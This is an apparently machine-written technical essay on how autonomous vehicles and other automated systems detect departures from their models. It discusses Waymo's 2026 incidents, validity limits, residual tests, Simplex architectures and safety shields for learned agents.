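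It is hard to say how much of this was a failure of fallback behaviour. Human drivers were stuck in the same traffic for hours, and a robotaxi in a queue of stationary cars may be doing nothing wrong. But according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, the mayor wrote to the state that automated vehicles had become immobilised in travel lanes and eventually brought traffic to a standstill. If the cars were waiting for remote staff, the fallback that failed in December had failed again. Waymo's statement to the station did not make clear whether they were.

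The improvements made after the blackout might not have helped. A crowd caused the problem, so marking the region as blacked out would have been the wrong instruction. If the cars had lost their connection, they might not have received any instructions.

*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some cars also ran out of battery power in the jam. Waiting for help works only if a car can wait as long as necessary, but its computers and sensors use electricity even when it is stationary. Once the battery is empty, the car cannot pull over or follow a remote worker's instructions.

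Two other Waymo cars drove over lit fireworks that night, and at least one of the cars caught fire. Those incidents concern how the cars recognise and avoid objects in normal driving, not what they do when they need help.

### The November restriction and recalls

California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the agency cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. It also cited a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt at the construction site and that there had been no collisions. It then paused freeway trips in its other markets too.

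On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with the federal regulator, NHTSA, one concerning closed freeway lanes and one concerning junctions where people direct traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

Waymo's cars had had trouble with closed lanes for months. Waymo had suspended freeway service in May because of construction zones, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall over cars that had driven past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the November recall notice lists at least eight further incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the risk, but within days three more cars entered lanes workers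 had closed with cones.

The closed-lane incidents do not appear to involve a fallback. In the published descriptions, cars failed to recognise or avoid a closed lane and kept driving, without any sign that they had stopped relying on their normal driving software or requested help. The same is true of the car that tried to pass the police. In the blackout, cars stopped and sent requests faster than the staff could handle them, whereas on the freeways they kept driving when they should have slowed down or stopped. More remote staff would shorten the queue in a blackout but would not help when a car sends no request.

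The recall of cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals at junctions is closer to the events of December. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers direct traffic both at busy events and during outages. Ignoring an officer is a fault in ordinary driving when the lights work, but when they are out it is also a failure of the four-way stop rule, which would let a car cross once its turn came. Because Waymo has reduced confirmation requests in blackouts, its cars will more often have to notice the officer themselves.

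## Detecting a departure from inputs and prediction errors

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes without requesting help. A car can switch to a fallback or ask a person only after a monitor detects a problem. Some monitors check whether a model's inputs resemble the conditions under which it was validated, while others compare its predictions with measurements. Input checks come early but miss conditions that the inputs don't reveal, which prediction-error checks can detect, though sometimes too late to avoid harm.

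### Declared limits

The simplest check compares each input with a limit set in advance, as a propofol pump does when it rejects a BMI above a certain value. This check needs almost no computing power, and the reason for an alarm is easy to see. Engineers take the limits from experience, from tests or, for some controllers, from a safety proof.

Experts can disagree about where a model's limit belongs. The "bicycle model" of a car merges each pair of wheels into one, and its most common version treats the force on a tyre as proportional to how much the tyre slips. This works only in gentle bends, so researchers restrict the model to a range of lateral (sideways) acceleration. *Model Validity in Observers* (Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle, 2025) cites one group that accepted this version up to 0.4g and another that accepted it only up to 0.2g.

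Bou Ghosn and colleagues compared four models using about 45 minutes of recordings from an Audi A6. Every 0.02 seconds, they reset each model to the car's true state and measured its error in predicting the next state. Errors were clearly larger on drives where lateral acceleration peaked above about 0.5g. On those drives, the bicycle model's average error in sideways speed almost doubled, from 0.020 to 0.038 metres per second. With a more elaborate tyre formula, the increase was from 0.013 to 0.019.

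The figure of 0.5g is approximate. None of the 28 drives had a peak between 4.1 and 4.9 metres per second squared, so the change could begin anywhere from 0.42g to 0.5g. Each drive's average also mixes gentle and hard driving. Bou Ghosn and colleagues set no tolerance and leave engineers to decide how much accuracy their application needs.

A fixed limit can also fail completely on a slippery road. If the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.3, as it might be on packed snow, the tyres cannot produce more than 0.3g. The car would slide out of a bend without reaching 0.5g, and the monitor would report no problem. Bou Ghosn and colleagues cite a better limit for a simpler bicycle model: lateral acceleration must stay below 0.5μg, which is 0.15g on this snow. But the car cannot measure μ directly, so it cannot calculate this limit on slippery roads, where the limit matters most.

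### The applicability domain of a toxicity model

Separate limits also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Chemists face this problem when they predict a chemical's effects from its structure, because their models may take dozens of numerical inputs. These "descriptors" represent features such as a molecule's shape or how strongly it repels water. In 2004 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, adopted the principle that such a model should have a defined "applicability domain", the range of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable. Many of these models are learned, but engineers can also check whether an input falls within the domain of a hand-written formula if they have kept the data they used to validate it.

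Hou, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption*, predict how strongly chemicals bind to a protein that carries thyroid hormones in the blood. A chemical that takes a hormone's place on this protein can disturb the body's hormone supply. The group trained its models on 1,001 chemicals, using 25 descriptors. For each new chemical, it calculates the leverage,

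h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where x is the list of the new chemical's descriptors and X is the table of descriptors for the training chemicals, with one row for each. (The raised T means swapping rows and columns.) Leverage measures how far a chemical lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for how widely each descriptor varies and which ones vary together. A chemical is outside the domain if its leverage exceeds

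h* = 3(p + 1)/n,

where p is the number of descriptors and n the number of training chemicals. Here the threshold is 3 × 26/1,001, or about 0.078, roughly three times the average leverage of the training chemicals.

In an idealised case, the descriptors are uncorrelated and each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Leverage is then the sum of their squares divided by n, and a chemical leaves the domain when that sum passes 78. A chemical with all 25 descriptors about 1.8 standard deviations from average would be outside, although none of those values would look odd alone. But a chemical with only one unusual descriptor can pass even if that descriptor is more than 8 standard deviations from average. A limit on each descriptor would catch the second chemical but miss the first, so the two checks work best together.

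A chemical inside the domain may still get a poor prediction. Of the 299 chemicals in Hou and colleagues' final test, 96.0% were inside the domain, but the best model explained only 55% of the variation in measured binding across the test set, compared with 89% for its training chemicals. Leverage describes where a chemical lies among the training data. It doesn't show whether the model learned the right relationship there. It also covers only the 25 descriptors that the group selected from more than 5,600. A chemical could be unlike all the others in a discarded feature, a hidden condition that neither the model nor the leverage check takes into account.

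The training data may also have gaps in the middle. In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) explain that neither a set of ranges nor the smallest convex region around the data can reveal an empty space inside. Leverage can be even more misleading. If half the training molecules are small and half are large, a medium-sized one lies near the centre and has low leverage, although the training data contain nothing like it.

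Checking the distance to the nearest training chemicals would expose this gap. But this requires choosing a cutoff distance, and Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rule for choosing one. They suggest testing any boundary by comparing the model's errors on both sides. If the model predicts chemicals outside the boundary more accurately than those inside, the boundary is probably in the wrong place.

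Combining several checks can be stricter or more lenient than using one, depending on how many must accept. *GenoITS*, a tool for predicting genetic damage from chemicals, runs four checks and accepts a chemical if any of them does, though it also tells the user which ones did. Suppose each check wrongly accepts 10% of unsuitable chemicals and their errors are independent. Requiring only one check to accept would let through 34% of the unsuitable chemicals. Requiring all four would let through 0.01%, but would also reject more of the suitable ones. A laboratory can test a rejected chemical directly, but a moving car must still be controlled somehow when its fallback is rejected.

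Many published models have no stated boundary. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* reports that 32 models of thyroid disruption, about 37% of the total, had no explicitly defined domain.

Measuring distance is harder when the inputs are of different kinds. In *Towards a Validity Frame of Multi-Modal Surrogate Models for Traffic Simulation*, Biglari, Gomes and Denil (2025) trained neural networks to predict waiting times in a simulated district of Antwerp. The networks were accurate within the range of their training data but not when traffic was twice as dense as in the heaviest training scenarios. Each input combined traffic-light settings with the number of cars on every road. They measured straight-line distance between these inputs but warned that the right measure depends on the subject. Combining both kinds of input in one distance requires deciding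 how many extra cars matter as much as a change in the lights.

### Validity frames at runtime

A validity frame can store such boundaries in a form that software can read. It records what the model predicts, how much error is acceptable, the experiments used to test the model, and the conditions in which it passed. These conditions include "influencing factors", such as air temperature, which are not part of the model but affect whether its predictions are right.

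Van Mierlo and colleagues showed what can go wrong without this record by having software design an electrical filter using the simplest model of a resistor. In simulation the filter matched the specification almost perfectly, but the real circuit behaved quite differently because the resistor was operating outside the model's limits for both temperature and frequency. When they gave the software these limits, it produced a different circuit, whose measurements agreed with the simulation.

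A frame can also record how quickly a model's error grows beyond the limit. A system might keep using the model for a while if the error grows slowly, but should go to a safe state at once if it grows quickly. This matters for fallbacks because a slightly inaccurate fallback may be better than none.

*Validity Frames for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Biglari, Denil and Gomes) proposes a graded measure of trust based on distance from earlier validation experiments. In its example, software chooses the stiffness of a car's suspension by simulating the car at its owner's usual speeds. A spring of 12,000 newtons per metre is best at lower speeds and one of 35,000 at higher speeds. If a new driver goes much faster, the softer setting is outside its envelope even though the suspension model still applies. The monitor then triggers a new search for the best setting.

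Braun and colleagues suggest generating monitors automatically from recorded limits, so that an alarm identifies which variable broke a limit and when. They acknowledge that such records are necessarily incomplete, because no description of public road conditions can cover everything. The monitors therefore cannot check a factor that the designers left out of the record.

The motorway simulation in which a car chose its prediction model by checking another car's indicator light was an experiment with validity frames. During design, Biglari and Denil recorded the conditions for each model in a graph, then converted it by hand into a decision tree that the car could search quickly. The car could use a less detailed model, such as a formula that ignored acceleration, if it suited the state of the indicator and led to the same decision as a more detailed one. Running both models every time to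 compare them would have saved no computing power, so the method relies on a chart prepared in advance that shows where their decisions agree.

Biglari and Denil did not report how much computing time the switching saved, and they assumed that the models had already passed validation. They mentioned that a designer could add weather and road conditions as factors. Without those factors, a wet road would not have affected which model the car used.

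### Finding where the decision changes

The idea of comparing decisions rather than predictions became a method in its own right. Biglari and Denil (2025), in *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)*, treat a simple model as valid wherever

D(m_s(x)) = D(m_h(x)),

where m_s is the simple model, m_h a detailed one and D the rule that turns a prediction into a decision. If the decision is itself a number, the two results need only agree within a tolerance.

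The two patients both had Friedewald errors of 20 mg/dL. The error put the first patient's LDL on the wrong side of the level at which doctors consider additional drugs, but left the second patient's well above it. The equation is therefore invalid for this decision in the first patient but valid in the second.

DOTechnique finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Suppose two models lead to the same decision when another car is 200 metres ahead but to different decisions when it is 40 metres ahead. DOTechnique tries 120 metres. If the decisions agree there, the boundary is between 40 and 120 metres, so it tries 80 next. Eight tests locate the boundary to within a metre.

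Biglari and Denil applied this to a simulated three-lane motorway with six cars around the automated one. For each of these cars, they searched over position, then over speed at each valid position, then over acceleration at each combination of the two. With 50 positions and 50 speeds at each, every car would need 2,500 searches over acceleration. They acknowledge that the method scales poorly, but knowledge of the subject can eliminate some tests. For example, if a machine weighing 15,220 kg cannot brake safely on a 19-degree slope, there is no need to test a heavier one on a steeper slope.

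The search assumes a single boundary in each direction, so it can miss an isolated region where the models disagree. It also judges the simple model against the detailed one. If both assume a dry road, they may make the same wrong decision on ice, and the simple model would still count as valid. Biglari and Denil also restricted their search to gaps of at least 30 metres, which excludes the 10-metre cut-in that caused extreme braking in the Intelligent Driver Model. They tested the technique on only one simulated example and call for more examples.

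### Comparing predictions with measurements

Ice does not appear among the inputs of a braking formula, but it changes how the car slows down. A residual test looks for such effects. The model predicts a quantity, a sensor measures it, and the software subtracts one from the other to get the residual, r. Some difference is normal, so the software divides the residual by its expected standard deviation, σ, and squares the result:

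q = (r/σ)².

If the model is valid and the errors follow a normal distribution, q follows a chi-square distribution and exceeds 6.6 only 1% of the time. Suppose a car should brake at 8 metres per second squared but achieves only 3, and the standard deviation of the errors is 1. The residual's magnitude is 5, so q is 25, far above the threshold.

To test several quantities together, the software calculates rᵀS⁻¹r, where r is now a list of residuals and S is a table of their expected variances and covariances. For three quantities, the 99% threshold is 11.3. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a vehicle's motion from its sensors, already calculates r and S at every step, so the test adds little computation.

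The result depends heavily on the expected error. If engineers set σ to 2 instead of 1, the same weak braking gives a q of 6.25 and no alarm. Bou Ghosn and colleagues ran Kalman filters with all four of their car models and calculated the expected errors separately for each drive from errors already measured. This compared the models fairly at their best, but a car on the road has to use values chosen beforehand. If engineers choose large values to cover difficult drives, the test becomes less sensitive on every drive.

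A residual test also covers only what the car can measure. The Audi's standard sensors measured its accelerations and rate of turn, but not its sideways speed. In hard bends, the filters still estimated the rate of turn well because they could correct it against a direct measurement, but their estimates of sideways speed got worse. The researchers knew about the worse estimates only because they had fitted the car with a more accurate reference sensor.

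### Why the braking alarm comes late

The residual in the braking example appears only when the driver or software brakes hard. While a car cruises at constant speed, the model predicts no braking and the sensor measures none, whether the road is dry or icy.

Gentle braking reveals little more. The Dugoff tyre formula, which Bou Ghosn and colleagues also tested, shows why. For braking in a straight line with little slip, it is approximately

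F = Cτ, if Cτ is at most M/2,

F = M − M²/(4Cτ), if Cτ is larger.

Here F is the braking force, C is the stiffness of the tyre and M is the greatest force the road allows. The slip, τ, measures how much slower the wheel turns than it would if it rolled freely. The first line does not contain M, so the formula gives the same slip on every surface as long as the car uses less than half the available grip.

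The table gives the slip needed for different levels of braking, relative to the slip on a road with unlimited grip.

| Braking (m/s²) | Dry road, μ = 0.9 | Slippery road, μ = 0.5 | Snow, μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.05 | impossible |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.66 | impossible |

At 1 metre per second squared, the three surfaces cannot be told apart. At 2, the wheels slip 15% more on snow, but worn or underinflated tyres could also change the slip. The slippery road becomes easy to recognise only at about 4, when the car is already using more than 80% of the available grip. Real tyres change more gradually than the formula suggests, but they present the same difficulty.

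Any braking the car achieves does establish a minimum. If it has just braked at 3 metres per second squared, the road at that point allows at least 3. The formula for a safe following distance needs this kind of minimum for the rear car. But to establish a minimum of 4, the car would have to brake at 4, which passengers would not tolerate as a routine test. The result would also apply only to the stretch of road where the car braked.

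An alarm during an emergency stop may not help. In the earlier example, a car on ice could brake only half as hard as assumed and hit the car ahead. Detecting the shortfall immediately would not have improved the tyres' grip. The car might have been able to steer around the one ahead, or it could have kept a longer gap if it had detected the ice on an earlier stop.

### Estimating friction before an emergency

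Estimating friction in advance therefore requires evidence other than hard braking. Cameras and thermometers can provide some before the car reaches a slippery patch, but they measure the road's appearance or temperature rather than its grip. Cars that have already braked there could provide better evidence by sharing their measurements, as in the continually updated map that Mobileye's researchers suggested. But those cars may have had better grip on the same stretch.

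The same error in the friction estimate matters far more on ice than on a dry road. At 25 metres per second, a car needs 40 metres to stop if μ is 0.8 and 46 if it is 0.7. It needs 159 metres if μ is 0.2 and 319 if it is 0.1. An estimate that is too high by 0.1 makes the real stopping distance 14% longer than expected on the dry road and twice as long on ice. An estimator's average error over all surfaces could be small even if the estimator was useless on ice.

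A car can allow for uncertainty by assuming less grip than it estimates. Suppose it estimates μ at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. To be 99% confident of having at least the assumed grip, it should use 0.27. In the earlier following-distance example, with both cars travelling at 25 metres per second, this increases the required gap from 43 metres to 103. A more precise estimate would allow a shorter gap on an equally slippery road.

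### False alarms and slow drift

The Audi's standard sensors take 50 readings a second, so testing every reading against a 99% threshold would give a false alarm every two seconds on average. Raising the threshold to 23.9 reduces this to one reading in a million, or about one false alarm in five and a half hours. The icy stop, with a q of 25, would still trigger the alarm, but worn brakes that achieved 5 metres per second squared instead of 8 would not, because their q is only 9. These calculations also assume that errors in successive readings are independent, but a hill, for example, affects many readings in a row.

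False alarms can outnumber real ones even when each stop counts as a single test. Suppose one stop in 10,000 is on ice, and the test detects all of these but gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million stops there are 100 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If each alarm triggered a fallback, about 99% of the fallbacks would be unnecessary, and some might create new risks, such as a car stopping on a motorway. People may also learn to ignore the alarm, as airline crews had sometimes doubted stall warnings before the Air France 447 crash.

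Slow changes may never cross the threshold. If wear reduces a car's braking from 8 to 7 metres per second squared, a single stop typically gives a q of only about 1 or 2. Averaging the residuals of 25 stops reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.2, so the same shortfall gives a q of 25.

A running total is usually faster. After each stop, the software adds the shortfall minus 0.5, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 5. A constant shortfall of 1 triggers the alarm after about ten stops on average, while sound brakes trigger a false alarm about once in 900 stops.

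Neither method works if the software keeps adjusting its prediction to match recent stops. The brakes could then lose half their strength over several years without producing a large residual. To detect this, engineers can also compare the current braking strength with a fixed minimum, or with the strength measured when the car was new.

Van Mierlo and colleagues list a fault in the machine, an error in the model and unsuitable simulation settings as possible causes of a mismatch, and an alarm alone does not show which one occurred. Biglari and colleagues suggest using the validity frame to narrow down the cause. A large residual inside the frame would indicate a real fault, while one outside it might mean only that the model did not apply. They leave this method for future work, and it requires a complete frame. If the frame omits friction, a car on ice appears to be inside it, and the software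 would wrongly report a brake fault. During an emergency stop the cause hardly matters, because the car needs a longer stopping distance either way.

### Sensors that share a fault

A residual test can also miss a problem when the measurement is wrong. Suppose a car calculates its deceleration from wheel speed. If the wheels lock on ice within a quarter of a second at 20 metres per second, the calculated deceleration is 80 metres per second squared, although the car has barely slowed. A test for weak braking would not detect the problem. Anti-lock brakes make this error less likely by keeping the wheels turning.

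An accelerometer avoids that error but overstates the deceleration of a car going downhill, because it does not register gravity's pull along the road. If the car slows at 3 metres per second squared on a slope of one in ten, the accelerometer reads about 4.

Adding identical sensors does not help if one cause affects them all, as ice probably did with the speed probes on Air France 447. The flight computers' rule against a speed drop of more than 30 knots in one second was a crude residual test. An airliner in normal flight cannot slow down that fast, at 1.6 times the acceleration of gravity, so the rule could detect a false reading even when all the probes agreed. It would miss a probe that iced up slowly.

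The measurement used to test a model should have different sources of error from the model's inputs. The wheel-rotation check that stopped the Cruise car met this condition, but the 60-knot cut-off that silenced Air France 447's stall warning did not, because it relied on the same speed probes as the warning.

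## What proofs about fallbacks cover

Detecting a problem helps only if the fallback can still deal with it. Engineers can sometimes prove in advance that the fallback can, but the proof holds only if the real machine behaves like their mathematical model.

### The Simplex guarantee

In a Simplex system, the proof concerns the recoverable set, R, and has two parts. Every state in R must be safe, and the fallback must keep the system in R once it is there:

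if x(t₀) is in R, then x(t) is in R at every later time t.

Hobbs and colleagues call the second property forward invariance. The two parts give the Simplex guarantee that the system never leaves the safe set if it switches to the fallback while the state is in R and the plant (the machine and its surroundings) behaves as modelled.

The proof does not depend on the main controller, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof. But the monitor has to switch to the fallback in time. If it checks only at intervals, it must allow for how far the main controller could move the system before the next check.

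### The recoverable set of a trolley

Suppose a trolley with a mass of 100 kg runs on a straight rail and must stay within 1 metre of the middle. Let p be its distance from the middle in metres and v its speed in metres per second. The fallback pushes it with a force of −400p − 100v newtons, which acts like a spring pulling it to the middle and a brake slowing it down. Dividing by the mass gives the acceleration:

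dv/dt = −4p − v.

To find a recoverable set, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases while the fallback is in control. Here, one such function is

V = 4p² + v²,

which behaves like the combined energy of the spring and the moving trolley. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 8pv + 2v(−4p − v) = −2v²,

which is never positive. A trolley that starts with V at or below 4 therefore stays there, and p cannot exceed 1. The states with V ≤ 4 form an ellipse on a graph of position against speed. At the middle of the rail, the ellipse allows speeds up to 2 metres per second. At 0.6 metres from the middle it allows 1.6, and at 1 metre the trolley must be stationary. The motor must be able to push with up to 447 newtons, the largest force that the fallback commands within the ellipse.

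For linear systems with linear limits, engineers can compute both the fallback and the switching rule with standard optimisation software. Mehmood and colleagues point out that no such direct method exists when the physics or the limits are nonlinear, which restricts the use of the original Simplex design.

Suppose someone loads another 100 kg onto the trolley. The motor pushes as before, but the acceleration is only half as large. The rate of change of V becomes 4pv − v², so V now increases whenever the trolley moves outwards at a speed below 4p. A Lyapunov function that fits the heavier trolley is 2p² + v². Its ellipse allows only 1.4 metres per second at the middle of the rail, but the monitor still uses the old ellipse.

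If the main controller fails as the trolley passes the middle at 1.9 metres per second, V is 3.6 and the monitor classifies the state as recoverable. The trolley turns back after 0.68 metres with the normal load, but with the double load it reaches 1.05 metres, which is past the limit. The monitor had the correct position and speed throughout, but it could not observe the mass.

The ellipse is a cautious estimate, since a normally loaded trolley could pass the middle at 2.8 metres per second and still turn back in time. With double the load, that speed falls to 1.8 metres per second. This margin allows for some extra load when the trolley starts from the middle, but the proof does not establish how much.

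### L1Simplex and Black-Box Simplex

In 2013, Xiaofeng Wang, Naira Hovakimyan and Lui Sha proposed L1Simplex, in which the fallback adapts to changes in the plant. The fallback compares the machine's motion with a model's prediction, treats the difference as a disturbance and adjusts its command to cancel it. A filter keeps rapid changes out of the correction. The theory gives a limit on how far the machine can stray from its intended motion, as long as the change in the plant stays within a stated range.

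For the loaded trolley, an adaptive fallback would detect the weak acceleration and push harder. It would need up to 894 newtons to restore the original motion fully, so a motor limited to 500 newtons could not always do it. Adapting also does not help a car whose tyres are already using all the available grip on an icy road.

Black-Box Simplex drops the requirement to prove the fallback safe and instead checks a specific plan at each step. The main controller proposes a command, and the fallback adds commands to bring the system into a state it can maintain forever, such as standing still. A decision module then simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

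The proof requires the system to start with a safe plan. After that, the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, and the remainder of a safe plan is also safe. The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers give bad commands. By contrast, Neural Simplex, which retrains a learned controller during operation, needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance.

A module that rejected every new plan would satisfy this safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second result. The main controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves a way to recover, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

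The design was tested on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre. The main controller sent each aircraft straight across, which would have caused a collision. The fallback was a set of neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had considered only two aircraft at a time. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that defines a near mid-air collision. It accepted only plans that ended with the aircraft flying almost level and moving apart.

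| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone (feet) | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 |

The networks alone kept four aircraft safe but sent them on unnecessarily wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended routes. The group of 15 aircraft formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

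A margin of half a foot is possible only when the predictions are almost perfect. The simulated aircraft apparently followed the same equations that the decision module used to predict their motion, so the test shows that the method handles bad controllers but not how it would handle an inaccurate model. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model, but they do not consider this a heavy burden because conventional control theory needs one too.

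The module can allow for some error by checking every state that the system might reach. In a test with seven simulated robots, this check took about 2 milliseconds when small disturbances could affect each robot's position and velocity at every step. Engineers have to choose the largest disturbance that the check assumes, and the guarantee no longer holds if a real disturbance exceeds it.

Computing time could also be a problem. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a one-minute prediction for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds on one processor. The controllers made a new decision every two seconds. The design would remain safe by following its stored plan, but it would often overrule the main controller. Simulating the aircraft in parallel would reduce the time to about one second.

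### ModelPlex and the bouncing ball

The trolley's monitor could have detected the extra load by checking whether V ever rose under the fallback, which the proof had ruled out. ModelPlex derives such checks from a safety proof. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains the need for them with the example of an engineer who proves a model of a bouncing ball safe and then renames the file "car", which does not make any car safer.

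The engineer first writes a model that combines the controller's decisions with the equations of motion, and proves it safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. ModelPlex then produces two formulas that compare the states before and after a step. The first, the controller monitor, tests whether the model allows the controller's decision. The second, the model monitor, tests whether the model allows the whole step, including the physical motion.

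Platzer's example is a proof that a ball dropped from rest at height H always stays between the ground and H. Platzer assumes that the ball falls under gravity, g, and bounces without losing speed. If x is the ball's height and v is its velocity, then v² + 2gx always equals 2gH, so x cannot exceed H.

The bounce plays the part of the controller. Writing x⁺ and v⁺ for the values after a step, the controller monitor requires v⁺ = −v when the ball is on the ground and v⁺ = v when it is in the air. The main condition of the model monitor is

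2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)².

Suppose the ball falls 1 metre, hits the ground at 4.43 metres per second and rebounds at 3.54, or 80% of that speed. The controller monitor raises an alarm because the rebound speed should have been 4.43. The model monitor does too, because the two sides of its equation should be equal, but between the release and the first rebound the left side is −19.6 and the right side is −12.5. Platzer notes that real balls violate both conditions because they lose energy when they bounce.

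Yet this ball is in no danger of rising above H. The alarms mean that the proof no longer applies, not that harm is near. An engineer could avoid them by proving the ball safe for any loss of speed in the bounce. The equation would then become

2g(x⁺ − x) ≤ v² − (v⁺)²,

which the real ball satisfies. If someone hit the ball downwards, adding energy, the condition would fail, and rightly so, because the ball could then bounce higher than H. A residual test might raise an alarm whenever the ball's motion differed much from the best prediction, but this check allows any difference that does not affect the proof.

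ModelPlex formulas use exact real numbers, which a processor cannot handle quickly enough. Another tool, VeriPhy, translates the formulas into machine code and proves each stage of the translation correct.

### Vetoing a command and discovering a change in the physics

A command has no effect until the actuators carry it out, so a monitor can reject it and send the fallback's command instead. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that this keeps the system within the set covered by the safety proof, as long as the plant follows the model.

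By contrast, a monitor can detect a change in the physics only from its effects, as with the late braking alarm on ice. By the time those effects appear, Mitsch and Platzer write, "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else".

They do have a theorem about recovering from such a violation, but it only covers a fallback that takes over at the start of the step in which the violation occurs, before the monitor has detected anything wrong. The theorem also assumes that the plant follows the model from then on.

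The first condition may matter little, since a car that travels at 25 metres per second and checks its motion ten times a second covers only 2.5 metres before the first alarm. The second condition matters more, because the ice that caused the alarm will usually still be under the wheels when the fallback brakes.

Real monitors must also tolerate sensor errors. Mitsch and Platzer's version accepts two successive readings if some pair of true values, each within the sensor's stated error of its reading, fits the model. This can miss a gradual change. Suppose a collision-avoidance system assumes that another aircraft flies at constant speed, and the speed sensor may be off by up to 0.1. Readings of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 show that the speed changed, because no constant speed is within 0.1 of both 0.5 and 0.8. The monitor still accepts them because it compares each reading only with the one before,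 and two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2.

They therefore developed a second version that stores the range of speeds still possible. In the example, the first reading leaves a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and the second narrows it to 0.55 to 0.6. The third would require a speed of at least 0.7, so the monitor raises an alarm. Both versions assume that no sensor exceeds its stated error. The iced-up probes on Air France 447 would have violated that assumption.

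### Shields for learned agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. During and after training, a shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to harm. The shield relies on an assumed model of the agent's surroundings.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. Its position is x and its speed v. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and it chooses between them at least once every T seconds. The shield lets it accelerate only if

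x + vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The left side is where the train would stop if it accelerated for another T seconds and then braked. At 30 metres per second, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 1, the train needs 450 metres to stop if it brakes at once, but the shield requires 495 metres before it allows another second of acceleration. If the brakes achieve only 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1, a train that accelerates with exactly 495 metres left passes the stopping point at nearly 14 metres per second, even though the shield allowed every action the agent took.

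Designers can also build a shield from logical rules by treating the task as a game between the agent and its surroundings. The rules are guarantees the agent must keep and assumptions about what its surroundings can do. A program computes the set of states from which the agent can always keep the guarantees, however its surroundings behave within the assumptions. This set serves as the recoverable set, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of it.

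### Repairing a shield's assumptions

If the environment breaks an assumption, the shield's behaviour is undefined. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If both occur, the two requirements contradict each other.

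Their system pauses the agent when it detects such a violation. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions so that they allow what just happened. A second program then tests whether the agent can still keep all its guarantees. If not, the system weakens the guarantees too and builds a new shield. In the mine, the pump then has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.

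Georgescu and colleagues trained agents under the original assumption and tested them in conditions where methane and high water sometimes occurred together. In the table, success means meeting the repaired guarantees, and a reward closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learned agent with a fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
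| Learned agent with the repairing shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller, original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The repairing shield lost little reward compared with the fixed shield and did much better than a fixed controller with the same repaired rules. It still overrode about 19% of the agent's actions. Two methods that train an agent to respect limits without a shield succeeded in only 1% of tests.

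A second experiment used *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. Once oxygen fell to a certain level, it ran out twice as fast as assumed. Fixed shields based on the original assumption failed. The repairing shield kept the submarine supplied by giving up the goals of reaching divers at certain depths. A shield that used the repaired rules from the start was equally safe, but its designers had to know about the faster oxygen loss in advance.

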